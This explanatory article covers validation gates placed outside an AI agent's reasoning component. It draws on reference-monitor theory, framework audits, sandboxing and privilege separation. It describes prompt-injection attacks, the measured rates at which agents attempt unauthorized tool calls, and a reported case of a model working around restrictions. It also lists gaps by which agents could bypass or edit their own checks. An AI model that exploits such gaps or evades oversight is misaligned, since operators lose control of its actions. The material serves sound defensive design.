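# Validation Gates That an AI System's Reasoning Component Cannot Modify

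## What the gate is and why it stands outside the reasoning component

A validation gate is a program that checks each action an AI system proposes and allows or blocks it before it runs. Such gates matter most for AI agents, systems in which a language model works through a task by calling tools to look up records, edit files, send network requests, or move money. The model only produces text, so another program has to read that text, identify any requested action, and carry it out if the gate allows it.

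The *reasoning component* decides which action to propose. It consists of the model and the loop of ordinary code that feeds the model inputs and collects its outputs. An *effect* is any change the system makes outside the reasoning component, such as a file write, a payment or a network request. The *executor* holds the keys and passwords and carries out the actions the gate allows. The *operator* runs the system and writes the *rules* the gate applies.

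### One refund, from proposal to payment

Suppose a support agent for a small online shop reads customer email, edits the shop's website files, and can issue refunds of up to 100 dollars.

A customer emails a shop to say that a 34-dollar mug arrived broken. The reasoning component reads the email, looks up the order and produces a structured request with an operation (refund), an order number, an amount (34) and a destination (the card used to pay). Before any money moves, the gate, which is a separate program, checks each field against its rules. The operation must be on the list of allowed operations, the amount must be a number between 0 and 100, and the destination must match the card in the shop's own order records, regardless of what the email says.

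If every check passes, the gate sends the request to the executor with a record of the approval. Only the executor has the key to the payment provider's service. It makes the refund and returns the result to the reasoning component. If a check fails, the gate sends a refusal to the reasoning component. The request is also refused if the gate crashes partway through or the order records do not respond, which engineers call failing closed.

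Many agents have weaker protection than this. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) audited the public code of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, three widely known kits for connecting models to tools. All three let a developer limit which tools the model can call, but by default none checks the values inside a call against a policy before the call runs. If a shop relied on these defaults and allowed its agent to issue refunds, the model would decide the amount and the recipient.

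### Anderson's three conditions

The idea is much older than language models. In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and some of those people could write and run their own programs. Keeping outsiders off the machine did not protect it from a hostile user with a legitimate account. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, proposed a *reference monitor*, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the operator has authorized. Anderson required that the mechanism always be invoked, be tamperproof, and be small enough to analyse and test completely. The support agent is in much the same position as Anderson's user, because it has legitimate access and can compose requests that nobody foresaw.

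Security engineers now call the "always invoked" condition *complete mediation*, which means that no effect can occur without passing the gate. Suppose the shop's refund tool goes through the gate, but the tool for editing the website can run any command on the web server, and the server keeps a copy of the payment key. Commands run through the editing tool could then use that key to issue refunds without passing the gate, and the 100-dollar limit would not apply to them. The operator would see such a refund on the payment provider's statement with no matching entry in the gate's log. The fix is to keep the key only with the executor.

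A failure of tamper resistance is harder to notice. Suppose the refund limit is stored in a settings file inside the website folder, which the agent is allowed to edit. If the agent changes the limit from 100 to 10,000, perhaps while trying to tidy old settings, the gate will enforce the wrong limit. The log won't reveal the problem because every oversized refund will have a proper approval. The operator can detect the change by comparing the settings file with the approved copy, and can fix the problem by moving the file to a place where none of the agent's tools can write.

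The size condition is the easiest to lose over time. Developers add special cases for gift cards, store credit and foreign currencies, then a parser for free-text notes, and after two years nobody can say how the gate will handle every possible request. Small gates have bugs too, but people can find them. An early prototype of Mellafe Zuvic's own gate enforced its money ceiling with a simple comparison, and the value NaN ("not a number") passed because every greater-than comparison with NaN is false. A suite of 48 hostile inputs exposed the bug, and the corrected gate requires a finite number between zero and the ceiling. Such testing is feasible for a gate with five checks.

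Anderson also checked the conditions against a real system, the Honeywell HIS 635 computer with its GCOS III operating system. Testers had already broken into GCOS III several times, so it was open to tampering. The check was also not always invoked. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but to read or write files the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with the memory check suspended. If the operating system itself is counted as the checking mechanism, the mechanism is 200,000 to 300,000 instructions long, far too large to analyze completely. The same argument applies to agents. If an operator excuses a gap in coverage by calling some large component "part of the gate", the gate then fails the size condition instead.

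NIST, the US standards institute, includes all three conditions in control AC-25 of SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls. The control's text, which CSF Tools' *AC-25* reproduces, repeats Anderson's wording almost exactly. The catalogue's low, moderate and high baselines are default sets of controls for increasingly sensitive systems. None of them includes AC-25, so an organisation that follows a baseline gets a reference monitor only if it chooses to add one.

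Current research on agents still builds on the same conditions, but papers differ in which they establish and which they assume. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves theorems about defences against prompt injection, the planting of instructions in text that a model will read. The theorems assume, among other things, that every tool call and every read of untrusted material passes through the monitor, and that the monitor decides requests one at a time, in a fixed order. *Kairos* (2026) ensures that its monitor is always invoked by placing it on the host where data enters and leaves, but assumes that the monitor is tamperproof and small. *Agenra* (2026) has a core of functions with machine-checked proofs, but still requires that the monitor and the path from monitor to tool be protected from modification. An operator can now get strong guarantees about what a gate decides,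 but is left to make sure that the deployed gate is still the one they cover.

### What "outside" means

A program's *privilege level* is what the operating system, the hardware or a remote service lets it read, write and call, whatever its code attempts. A gate stands outside the reasoning component when the reasoning component cannot change any code, memory or settings at the gate's privilege level. The reasoning component can only send the gate a request and receive an answer.

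OpenSSH, the standard program for logging in to remote machines, separates an unprivileged process that handles untrusted network traffic from a small privileged monitor that handles authentication. The two communicate over a narrow channel, so an attacker who takes over the exposed process does not automatically gain the monitor's privileges. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) applies the same split to agents, with the model in one process and the gate and executor in another.

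An instruction to the model is not outside in this sense, however firmly worded. The operator's standing instructions, the *system prompt*, reach the model in the same sequence of tokens as the customer's email. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, points out that a claim of authority inside untrusted text is just more tokens chosen by the attacker. The host computer can identify the source of each piece of text, but it has to enforce the difference itself.

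Moving the gate outside the reasoning component shortens the list of things that must be trusted, but some hardware and software must still work correctly for the gate to be effective. Security engineers call these the *trusted computing base*. For the shop, it includes the gate, its rules, the executor, the order records that supply the card number, the operating system that keeps the processes apart, the machine they run on, and the payment provider's check of the key. It also includes whatever installs new versions of the gate, which is easy to forget. Anderson gives a good test for drawing up the list. If the checking does not apply to a program, that program is part of the security apparatus and must itself be tamperproof and verifiable. Fokou concedes that PARALLAX has the same limit, since an attacker who compromises its trusted process defeats the whole design.

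The language model should not be part of the trusted computing base. If the 100-dollar limit depended on the model's behavior, the model would have to meet Anderson's size condition, and nobody knows how to test a language model completely. A model's answers can vary even when the input stays the same. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) gave models each case five times at temperature 0, a setting meant to make output repeatable, and the five answers agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time.

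### What the reasoning component may propose

The designer of a gate assumes that the reasoning component may propose anything. Suppose it requests a refund of 95 dollars to an account that never bought from the shop. It may have followed hidden instructions in a customer's email or mixed up two orders. Or training may have rewarded it for closing tickets quickly, and it learned that refunds end conversations. The gate receives the same request in all these cases and refuses it because the account has no purchase to refund.

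The gate deliberately ignores why a call was proposed. Mellafe Zuvic notes that detecting injected text is very different from detecting a model poisoned during training, but both end in a proposed call, where one check deals with either. Fokou extends the point to a model that is working correctly but is wrong about what the user wants. Jing makes the harshest assumption, treating the agent itself as an adversary that pursues a goal and may try to reuse an old approval or alter a file after the gate has passed it. Problems can also arise without an attacker. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported that the company's model Claude had worked around restrictions in both evaluations and internal use, with minimal real-world impact.

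The gate therefore cannot accept the reasoning component's justification for an action. If a request arrives with the note "the manager approved this by phone", the note comes from the same untrusted source as the request. Even if the model read the claim in an email rather than inventing it, Leong's point about claims of authority applies, because nothing in the text lets the model establish that the claim is genuine. Where a manager's approval matters, the record of it must reach the gate through a channel that the reasoning component cannot write to.

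The assumption gives the attacker broad control over proposals but strictly limits access. In Mellafe Zuvic's threat model, the adversary controls content but cannot change the tools or the policy. Fokou likewise rules out attackers who can alter the compiled program that contains the gate. These exclusions are reasonable for a research paper, but they hold in a live system only if someone has protected the tools, policy and program from such changes.

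### Whether a well-behaved model could do without a gate

One objection to the gate is that a well-trained, clearly instructed model will not propose bad refunds in the first place. On this view, the gate prevents nothing and only adds delay and the occasional *false denial*, the refusal of a legitimate action.

Some of the best evidence for the objection comes from a paper that argues against it. In preliminary runs, Fokou tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B on attacks from every category of a test suite. All three refused every harmful request, with or without safety instructions in the prompt and with or without a gate. A smaller model, Qwen 2.5 3B, complied in a brief manual test. Because the refusals were so uniform, Fokou dropped the models from the main evaluation and sent harmful calls directly to the gate.

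A perfect record on prepared attacks is real evidence, but only about those attacks. Even if each model had faced all 280 hostile cases in the suite, zero successful attacks would still be compatible with a true success rate of about 1%. The wording of the attack also matters a great deal. Mellafe Zuvic compared crude injected instructions with "task-aligned" ones, which present the same dangerous action as a step the user's task requires. gemma-3-12b-it never attempted the unauthorized call on the crude version, but did so at a rate of 0.571 on the task-aligned version. For mistral-large, the rate rose from 0.027 to 0.459.

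Mellafe Zuvic found that, under task-aligned text, twelve cheaper models attempted unauthorized calls at a mean rate of 0.603, and fifteen flagships at 0.189. These were attempts in a sandbox, not breaches. The figures come from one author's set of attacks, delivered one way in single-turn exchanges. Rates also varied widely among the flagships, with gemini-3.1-pro-preview at 0.000 and some others high. An operator can conclude that choosing a better model helps, but 0.189 is not a forecast for any particular flagship.

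In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran a more realistic test, in which agents with a command line worked through long tasks and encountered instructions planted in files, settings and program output. Attacks succeeded in 19.6% of runs on average across 19 models. The 19 included all three models that had refused everything in Fokou's runs, and the lowest rate was 3.2%. I take this as the clearest sign that Fokou's result of zero comes from the test rather than the models.

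Instructions do help. Nguyen and colleagues added safety instructions to the prompt and cut the success rate of a subset of especially successful attacks from 58.2% to 14.3%. Leong found that agents which deleted files on forged authority under a permissive prompt largely stopped when the prompt prohibited deletion. General ability offered less protection. In INFUSE, attacks succeeded somewhat less often against models that scored higher on a standard knowledge test, but the correlation was weak (r = −0.28).

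Jing's figures are the most alarming and need the most careful reading. Jing told claude-opus-5, deepseek-v4.1-flash and gpt-6-astra to require explicit approval before any dangerous action, then had each model judge 150 proposed operations five times. The models permitted the operation in 349 (78.1%) of the 447 readable decisions on plainly dangerous operations. Bypass attempts, which present a dangerous operation in a form that a simple text check would miss, succeeded 94.7% of the time.

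However, Jing counted a request for confirmation as permission, reasoning that an unattended agent would end up approving its own request. The prompt had told the models to seek approval, so a model that stopped to ask was following its instructions and still counted as a failure. One of the three models never refused outright, answering "execute" in 67.3% of its calls and "ask" in 32.7%. With a person there to say no, any of the 349 that were questions would drop out of the 78.1%. The models were also judging operations put in front of them, not working as agents on a task, so the experiment is a poor guide to how often an agent proposes something dangerous. It better shows what happens when an operator uses a prompted model as the gate and nobody is there to answer its questions.

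Scoring choices of this kind can affect the result more than anything else. Leong used three scoring rules on the same 14,294 trials, in which agents on 29 hosted models might delete a protected folder. The rule fixed before the experiment gave a mean rate of 1.21%. Also counting deletions of a parent folder, which would delete the protected folder too, gave 12.9%, and counting any delete call gave 20.2%.

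So the measurements do not yield one failure rate for ungated models, but the objection depends on whether the rate is low enough to withstand an attacker who can keep trying. INFUSE's best result is 3.2%. If we assume for simplicity that each hostile email is an independent try, the chance that at least one of a hundred succeeds is 1 − 0.968^100, or about 96%. With the gate in place, a successful email can yield at most 100 dollars, paid to the card used to buy the item.

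Good training still matters when a system has a gate, because the rules cannot catch everything. A 34-dollar refund for a mug that arrived intact passes every check in the example, so only the reasoning component's judgement can prevent it. The objection is also stronger for some effects than for others. *Kairos* distinguishes changes that a system can first make on a private copy from effects on outside parties, which become irreversible once sent. The shop could reasonably let the model use its own judgement when editing a draft of the website, then review the edits before publication. It would still need a control that the model cannot change to confine those edits to the draft.

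## Listing every route by which the system can act

An operator who wants complete mediation has to know every route from the reasoning component to an effect. The agent's list of tools is the natural place to start, but a check on one tool can miss another that does the same job. In DZone's *AI Coding Agent Guardrails* (2026), the developer Markus Eisele describes trying to keep a coding agent away from an application's configuration by attaching a check to the tool `write_file`. The agent made both of its edits with a different tool, `apply_diff`, so neither reached the check. Both edits were legitimate and the tests passed, and Eisele noticed the gap only by reading the record of tool calls. Eisele then extended the check to four editing tools, which still left shell commands uncovered.

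### Building the inventory

It helps to search both forward from the tools and backward from the harms. In the forward search, the operator takes each tool and checks what the program behind it could do with its permissions, regardless of the tool's description. In the backward search, the operator takes each harmful effect, such as money leaving the account, and finds every credential or permission that could allow it, and everywhere a copy of those credentials is stored. For the shop, the forward search finds the refund tool, and the backward search finds the copy of the payment key on the web server.

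A shell command needs particular care because it starts other programs (child processes) that inherit the command's permissions. A gate that approves the command line in effect approves whatever those programs do.

A *tool server* is a separate program that offers tools to the agent, usually over the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The gate can check the call sent to the server, but the server then acts with its own permissions. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) tested 22 such servers and found that 10 of them changed a call before it was executed. In one test of 16 servers, six passed the call to a shell as a single string, and on Windows four of those six altered a test input. The inventory should therefore record what each server does with a call after receiving it.

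A *sub-agent* is a second model loop that the first one starts to do part of a task. It may have all of its parent's tools, and its tool calls need to reach the same gate.

The routes operators most easily miss are files that a trusted program will later run. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) lists payloads that look like data but change what a system does, including patches, package manifests, install scripts and the files that configure automated builds. Its design treats each of these as a separate effect unless a validator limits what it can do. Plain text can also belong on the list if a comment or message can trigger a bot or another agent.

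The table below is an inventory for the shop. It assumes that the shop has added a web-request tool, a courier's tool server, a sub-agent that drafts replies, and a maintenance script in the website folder that an administrator's account runs every night.

| Route | Privilege used | Where the route is checked | What remains unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund tool | Payment key, held by the executor | Gate: operation, amount and card | Whether the mug really arrived broken |
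| Email reply | The shop's mail account | Gate: recipient must match the order | The wording, including any other customer's details |
| File-editing tool | Write access to the website folder | Gate: file path | What the new contents do once the web server runs them |
| Shell command | Everything the web server account can read, write or reach | Gate: text of the command | Child processes and the files and connections they open |
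| Web request | The server's internet connection | Gate: destination host | Data inside the request |
| Courier's tool server | The server's own login with the courier | Gate: tool name and arguments | Everything the server does after it receives the call |
| Sub-agent | The parent's tools, unless the shop narrows them | Gate, if the sub-agent's calls go through it | Any tool that the sub-agent loads for itself |
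| Copy of the payment key on the web server | The whole payments account | Nowhere | Refunds of any size to anyone |
| Nightly maintenance script | Administrator's account | Nowhere | Any line the agent adds to the script |

The last two rows are the most urgent. The shop should delete the copied key and move the script to a folder that the agent's account cannot write to. Until then, the operator can watch for changes made to the script outside a planned release.

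A first inventory is rarely complete. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes a gate built into an operating system for agents. An earlier version of the paper claimed that the gate mediated all 123 paths. A rebuilt test program found that it mediated 43 of 59, and the paper withdrew the claim. The gate did cover the tools and functions offered directly to agents. Six of the disclosed gaps were system calls, the low-level requests that programs make to the operating system.

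### Checking declared actions and checking what happens

An operator can put a check where the agent declares an action or where the computer carries it out. The first place is the *dispatcher*, the code that takes a tool name from the model's output, finds the matching function and calls it. A check there receives the request in the shop's own terms, such as a 34-dollar refund on a particular order, but no information about what the function does next. As *AgentKernel* (2026) points out, a malicious tool can pass a check of its arguments and then start other processes or open resources outside its declared scope.

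Programs must go through the operating system's kernel to open a file or a connection. According to *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a kernel-level check covers all system calls from the agent's process, and ordinary programs cannot avoid it without compromising the kernel. But the check receives only raw operations such as "connect" or "write". When the shop issues a refund, the kernel handles a connection to the payment provider and some encrypted bytes, neither of which shows whether the refund is for $34 or $34,000.

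Much the same applies at the network boundary. *The Agent Access Model*, Silverlock's design from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, notes that network controls can usually identify a connection's destination. They can enforce a rule about the recipient or the operation only if the protocol exposes that information or a trusted program decrypts the traffic.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) attributes the difficulty to missing layers. On an ordinary computer, the kernel controls which folders a browser may write to, and the browser, which can recognize cookies, controls which websites receive them. Agents turn broad instructions into low-level actions with no such layers in between.

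Designs therefore combine the two checks. The dispatcher check determines whether this refund is allowed, and the kernel or network check prevents refunds from happening any other way. In AgentKernel, the first check produces a list of permitted operations, which the system installs in the kernel before the tool's process starts. AARM recommends kernel checks as a backstop and warns vendors not to claim compliance based on kernel monitoring alone. Silverlock adds that the two checks should fail independently where possible, so that the network's rules still apply to a request that exploits a bug in the dispatcher.

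Without the lower check, coverage depends on every developer remembering to use the gate. In *AEGIS*, Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026) modify the client libraries of 14 agent frameworks so that each tool call waits for a decision, which adds a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. They state that the system does not defend against calls made outside the modified client. The external gate in *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) has the same dependence, but Khan adds two kernel-enforced routes that force network traffic through it. Shared files and local communication between processes still need their own controls.

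Kernel enforcement adds modest overhead but can check only some kinds of rules. *ActPlane* (2026), which enforces agents' rules at the operating-system level, slowed complete tasks by 1.9% to 8.4%. On 361 safety tasks, it prevented 74% of the unsafe behaviours that occurred without it. By design, it targets only the 45% of rules in its dataset that concern single events or sequences of events. Rules about content, such as what an edited file may contain, need other tools.

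### The framework audit

Mellafe Zuvic's audit of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit shows that developers get little of the dispatcher check by default. The audit examined whether each framework, after the model proposes a call, runs a deterministic check on the actual argument values before any effect, and refuses the call if that check fails or breaks down. To make the results reproducible, the audit names the exact code versions (commits) it examined: 00ad96c for LangChain, bdb323e for LangGraph, 520aa4e for LlamaIndex (version 0.14.23), and 0b4961f and f54c9e6 for Stripe's toolkit.

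LangChain and LangGraph look up a tool by name and call it with the model's input, in common cases after checking the input's form. LlamaIndex does much the same, and if the tool doesn't exist, it returns a "not found" result to the model without raising a security event. Stripe's toolkit adds a fixed list of allowed actions and relies on the payment key's limits. Within those limits, it forwards the model's choice of amount, customer and payment.

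Checking the format is not enough, because an attacker's account number has the same format as a legitimate one. Only a comparison with the operator's own records can tell them apart. Mellafe Zuvic demonstrated this with real LangChain code and a mock payment system. A fixed model output contained a request to redirect a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account, and LangChain's default dispatcher made the change. ScopeGate, Mellafe Zuvic's own gate, rejected the same request because the account was not on the operator's list.

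The audit shows what these versions do by default. A developer can add the missing check to any of them, and later releases may behave differently. The audit does not cover Stripe's remote tool server, whose code is not public.

### Why a callback is not a veto

LangChain lets developers register *callbacks*, functions that the framework runs on events such as the start of a tool call. Callbacks are useful for logging, but Mellafe Zuvic found that the value a callback returns does not act as a fail-closed veto. A callback can detect and record a bad refund, and the dispatcher can still issue it.

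A check is a veto only if the dispatcher waits for its result and blocks the action unless it receives an explicit "allow". The operator can test this by requesting a harmless action twice, making the check reject it the first time and crash the second, and confirming that the action did not run either time.

Even a control that pauses one action may leave others running. Khan tested six frameworks, five of which, including LangGraph, LlamaIndex and OpenAI's Agents SDK, can pause for a person's approval before an action runs. In all five, while one action waited for approval, another proposed in the same step could still run. If the shop's agent proposed a refund and a confirmation email together, the customer could receive the email before a manager rejected the refund.

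In Khan's tests with live models, an action ran during a pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. This happened every time a model proposed the two actions together, but on more natural customer-service tasks the models made their changes one at a time. An operator could therefore use such a framework for months without noticing the gap. Khan fixes this by sending every effect through one external gate, which also holds the second action until the person decides.

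### What Claude Code's sandbox covers

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is useful for practising an inventory because Anthropic documents many of the gaps. *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* describes a *sandbox*, a boundary that the operating system enforces around shell commands and their child processes. By default, a sandboxed command can write only to the working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. It has no direct network connection, and a separate proxy program checks each destination against an allowlist that starts empty.

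Claude Code's sandbox is off by default and doesn't run on native Windows. Even when it is on, the file tools, web tools, local tool servers and hooks (programs that Claude Code starts at set moments, such as before a tool call) run outside it. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* (2026) says the most common mistake is assuming that the sandbox restricts everything Claude reads.

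Some shell commands also run outside the sandbox. The user can exempt particular commands, and when a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude can ask to run it again outside. Depending on the settings, a person, a second model or an existing rule may approve that retry, and in one mode it runs without approval. If the sandbox cannot start because required software is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without the sandbox. According to Anthropic, an administrator can set `allowUnsandboxedCommands: false` to turn off the retry and `failIfUnavailable: true` to make Claude Code refuse to start without a working sandbox.

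Claude Code controls its file tools with *permission rules*, which it checks before a tool runs. A sandbox setting that blocks reading a file does not stop the file-reading tool, so blocking that tool takes a permission rule. On its own, the rule would not stop a Python script that opens the file itself, but when the sandbox is on, Claude Code adds the rule to the sandbox's limits. An operator who wants to protect a list of customers therefore needs both a permission rule and the sandbox.

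Tool servers are harder to cover. Permission rules can allow or deny a server's tools by name, but Anthropic notes that Claude Code skips any rule in a settings file written to match a server tool's arguments. A `PreToolUse` hook can fill that gap because, according to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, it receives the arguments and can block the call. It also runs for calls made by sub-agents, but only for the tools its configuration names, so it can miss a tool, as Eisele's did.

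None of this restricts what a local tool server or a hook does once it is running, because each is an ordinary program with the user's full access. To restrict them, the operator has to run all of Claude Code inside a boundary. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* lists several, including a container, a virtual machine and a version of the sandbox that wraps the entire process. Even then, the agent can leak data to any network destination the boundary allows and change any project file it may write to, so someone has to review those files before a program outside the boundary runs them.

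### Leaving the agent nothing to use outside the gate

An inventory is complete only if someone has thought of every route. The strongest safeguard against a missed route is to give the reasoning component, and every process it can start, no credentials and no network connection except the one to the gate. An attempt to use a forgotten route to the payment provider, for example, then fails with a login error or a refused connection. The operator can also learn from the failed attempt which route the inventory missed.

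Many agents still hold their own keys. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, found that agent systems improvise how they handle secrets because they lack standard practices. By default, shell commands in Claude Code can read stored login keys and inherit any secrets in the program's environment, even when the sandbox is on. Anthropic offers a setting that gives a command a placeholder instead of the real key. A proxy then inserts the real key only in requests to destinations the user has allowed.

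*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) tested a more complete separation. The agent's code named the connection it wanted to use, and a vault made the authenticated request without revealing the key. Requests to unrelated destinations received no credential. The test used only read-only requests on the researchers' own accounts. *CapSeal* (2026) explains that existing vaults can let a program use a key without seeing it, but are not enough for this purpose because they are designed on the assumption that the program is trustworthy.

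Hiding the key from the agent doesn't limit what the agent can do with it through the vault. If the shop's vault carried out any refund the agent described, an attacker could get refunds without stealing the key. The gate must therefore check each request before the vault acts on it, so the vault becomes the executor from the earlier example. Removing credentials also doesn't prevent actions that don't require them, such as editing files in a folder that the agent's account can already write to.

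### Credentials that end with the task

Sometimes a component on the agent's side needs a credential, for example when a sub-agent calls another company's service. The operator can limit what the credential allows and how long it lasts. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) compares the common types and concludes that none is enough alone. A fixed key usually covers a whole account and stays valid until someone replaces it. A token from OAuth, a widely used standard for delegating access, might grant permission to send email without specifying the recipient. Requiring the caller to prove that it holds a second, secret key makes a stolen token harder to reuse, but doesn't show that the agent is using the token for the right purpose.

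Silverlock combines several of these protections. When a task starts, a broker issues a credential that names the agent, the person it acts for and the task. The credential expires no later than the task does, and it works only with a proof key, which stays with the code that runs the tools and never reaches the model. A template written in advance limits what the task may do, and the system also removes any permission that the person who started the task lacks. The agent cannot add permissions later. For the shop, a refund task might get access to one order for ten minutes. If the payment provider offers only a fixed key for the whole account, the executor has to keep that key and the gate has to enforce the narrower limits.

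The same idea extends to sub-agents. In *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), a broker issues a new token each time one agent hands work to another. The token covers only the delegated task, works only for the agent that receives it, and stops working if the operator revokes the token it came from.

Silverlock's model also removes permissions during a task. In the paper's example, an agent compares a payment processor's report with a company's ledgers. Before the agent receives the confidential report, the system closes the agent's connections to the processor and to outside support. The agent then reads a hidden instruction in a ledger to send the account history to support. The tool check blocks the attempt, and the network would separately block a direct connection. The shop could likewise disable the web-request tool before the agent opens a customer's record. Silverlock presents this as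 a reference architecture and does not measure how well it works. It also does not settle how to handle an agent that serves several people with different permissions.

A system can still leak data through routes it is permitted to use. *DelegateGuard* (2026) tested restricted permissions on groups of cooperating agents. The restrictions cut the number of attacked workflows that leaked data from 38 of 45 to 9 of 45. All nine leaks came from code review, where the agents were allowed to post comments that outsiders could read. Silverlock's finance agent avoids this problem because it can only output a fixed form with a status and totals, without free text. The shop could use such a form for delivery updates, but a reply to an upset customer needs free text, so that row of the inventory stays partly unchecked.

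## Choosing the barrier between the reasoning component and the gate

A gate that receives every request still fails if the reasoning component can rewrite the gate. Whether it can depends on where the gate runs. If the shop's refund check is a function inside the agent's program, any code that runs in that program can change it. If the check runs on another machine, the agent can only send it messages.

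The table compares seven places to run a gate. The last column gives the fault that would let an agent change or avoid the gate even if everything else worked.

| Where the gate runs | What stops the agent from changing it | What the operator must trust | Main cost | Fault that voids the barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hook in the agent's process | Only the program's own code | The whole agent program and every library it loads | Almost none | Any code the agent can run in that process |
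| Protected memory inside the process | Memory keys in the processor | The gate, the kernel and an inspection of all executable code | Inspecting and sometimes rewriting programs | One uninspected instruction that changes the keys |
| Separate process and account | The kernel's separation of processes and accounts | The gate, the kernel and every program with administrator rights | Splitting the program in two | A shared account, a shared writable file or a kernel flaw |
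| Kernel | The processor's split between kernel and ordinary programs | The whole kernel and whatever loads rules into it | Specialist code with little information about what an action means | A kernel flaw, or administrator rights for the agent |
| Hypervisor or virtual machine | Memory tables outside the agent's virtual machine | The hypervisor, its virtual devices and the tools that manage it | Memory and start-up time | A hypervisor flaw, or a writable folder shared with the gate |
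| Separate machine or network gateway | No common memory or disk | The gateway's software, the network settings and the administrators | Another machine to run, and network delay | A second network route, or a login that works on both machines |
| Hardware enclave or security module | The processor or a dedicated device | The manufacturer and the code inside | Specialist programming | Physical access, a hardware flaw or an unchecked caller |

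The barriers get stronger roughly from top to bottom, but configuration can easily reverse the order. For example, a separate machine is a poor barrier if its administrator password is stored on the agent's machine.

### Gates inside the agent's process

Prempti, an experimental tool announced in May 2026, is a hook with a separate rule engine. According to CNCF, the open-source foundation that hosts the parent project, the hook sends each of a coding agent's tool calls to the rule engine before the call runs, and the engine returns allow, deny or ask. Prempti is easy to install because it needs no administrator rights. But it keeps custom rules in the user's home folder, so an agent that runs commands under the user's account may be able to edit them unless a rule or a sandbox prevents it. CNCF describes Prempti as a complement to sandboxing.

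Other tools keep even the rule engine in the agent's process. *AgentKernel* gives the example of Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, whose core policy engine is a library that the agent's program loads. Any code with access to the same interpreter could change the policy or skip the check.

A model that can only produce text has no such access. For an agent with three fixed tools and no way to run code, an in-process hook may be adequate. It stops being adequate if someone adds a shell tool or the program has a bug that lets an outsider run code in it.

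*ERIM* (Vahldiek-Oberwagner, Elnikety and colleagues, 2018) describes a stronger barrier within one process. Some Intel processors can tag each page of a program's memory with one of 16 keys, and a processor register controls which keys' pages the program can read or write. ERIM gives the trusted component's data its own key. Other code can reach that component only through a short routine that enables access to those pages, jumps straight to a fixed entry point, and disables access on return.

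The instruction that changes the register needs no special privilege, so untrusted code could use it to gain access to the protected data. To prevent this, ERIM inspects the program's machine code and accepts the instruction only if it is followed immediately by either the fixed entry point or a check that ends the program if the protected data is accessible. The bytes of two neighbouring instructions can also form this instruction by accident, and ERIM rewrites those sequences.

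An agent that installs packages or loads plug-ins keeps adding new machine code to its process, and the inspection has to cover all of it. Memory keys also don't protect files, because the kernel gives the whole process one set of permissions. The untrusted part could still edit a rules file that the process is allowed to write to.

ERIM's advantage is speed. Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues measured 11 to 260 processor cycles per change of permissions, which is at most 1% of a 2.6 GHz core's time at 100,000 switches a second. A comparable method that goes through the kernel takes about a microsecond per switch, or nearly 10% of the core's time at the same rate. That difference matters for a web server protecting its encryption keys, but an agent's gate has a much lighter load. At ten tool calls a second, a barrier that took 100 microseconds per call would use 0.1% of the time, so speed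 is rarely a good reason to keep the gate in the agent's process.

### Privilege separation in OpenSSH

A separate process under a separate account is usually the simplest barrier that an operating system can enforce. In *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003) describe how they rebuilt OpenSSH around one. Until then, the process that handled a stranger's network traffic had full administrator rights, because it needed them for a few operations such as checking a password. A bug anywhere in that process could give an attacker control of the machine.

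In the new design, a privileged monitor starts a child process to handle the traffic. The child first makes an empty folder its entire file system, then switches to an account that nothing else uses. From then on, the kernel stops it from interfering with the monitor's process. The two communicate through a socket, a two-way channel that the monitor creates before starting the child.

When the child needs a privileged operation, it sends the monitor a request, which the monitor checks against a table of what it accepts at that stage. At first, the child may request only key-exchange parameters and a signature, once each. After the key exchange, it may request only a user name lookup. Requests to check a password or another proof of identity become valid after that lookup. If the child sends an invalid request, the monitor shuts down.

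The monitor never gives the child the server's private key. The child sends data and receives a signature, just as the shop's agent sends a refund request and receives a result without holding the payment key.

Privilege separation moved about two thirds of OpenSSH's code, including libraries, out of the privileged part. The monitor's own code had 900 lines. Provos and colleagues estimated that two thirds of future bugs would no longer give an attacker extra privileges, but this assumes that bugs are spread evenly through the code. The known bugs are better evidence, because the new design would have contained all five that the paper discusses, including one in a compression library that no audit of OpenSSH's own code could have found. A login with compression took 0.777 seconds, up from 0.775. OpenSSH later made privilege separation mandatory.

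The interface is the obvious target after the split, because a compromised child can send malformed requests to try to trigger a bug in the monitor. Separate accounts did not stop the child from opening network connections to other programs on the same machine. A gate that accepts requests over a local network port must therefore also authenticate the caller.

### Rushby's separation kernel

OpenSSH's design relies on the kernel's isolation. *Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (Rushby, 1981) sets out what a kernel must guarantee for isolation to hold. It starts with a system in which each component has its own machine and information can travel only along installed cables. A *separation kernel* recreates this arrangement on one processor, so that no component can distinguish the shared machine from a private one. Rules about which messages are acceptable belong in separate components,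 not in the kernel.

One of Rushby's examples is a device that encrypts traffic between a computer and a network. A "red" component handles the unencrypted data, a "black" component sends packets to the network, and an encryption unit sits between them. Red must also send packet headers to black unencrypted, along a bypass. Red's software is too large to verify, so the design puts a small program called a *censor* on the bypass to check that each message looks like legitimate header traffic.

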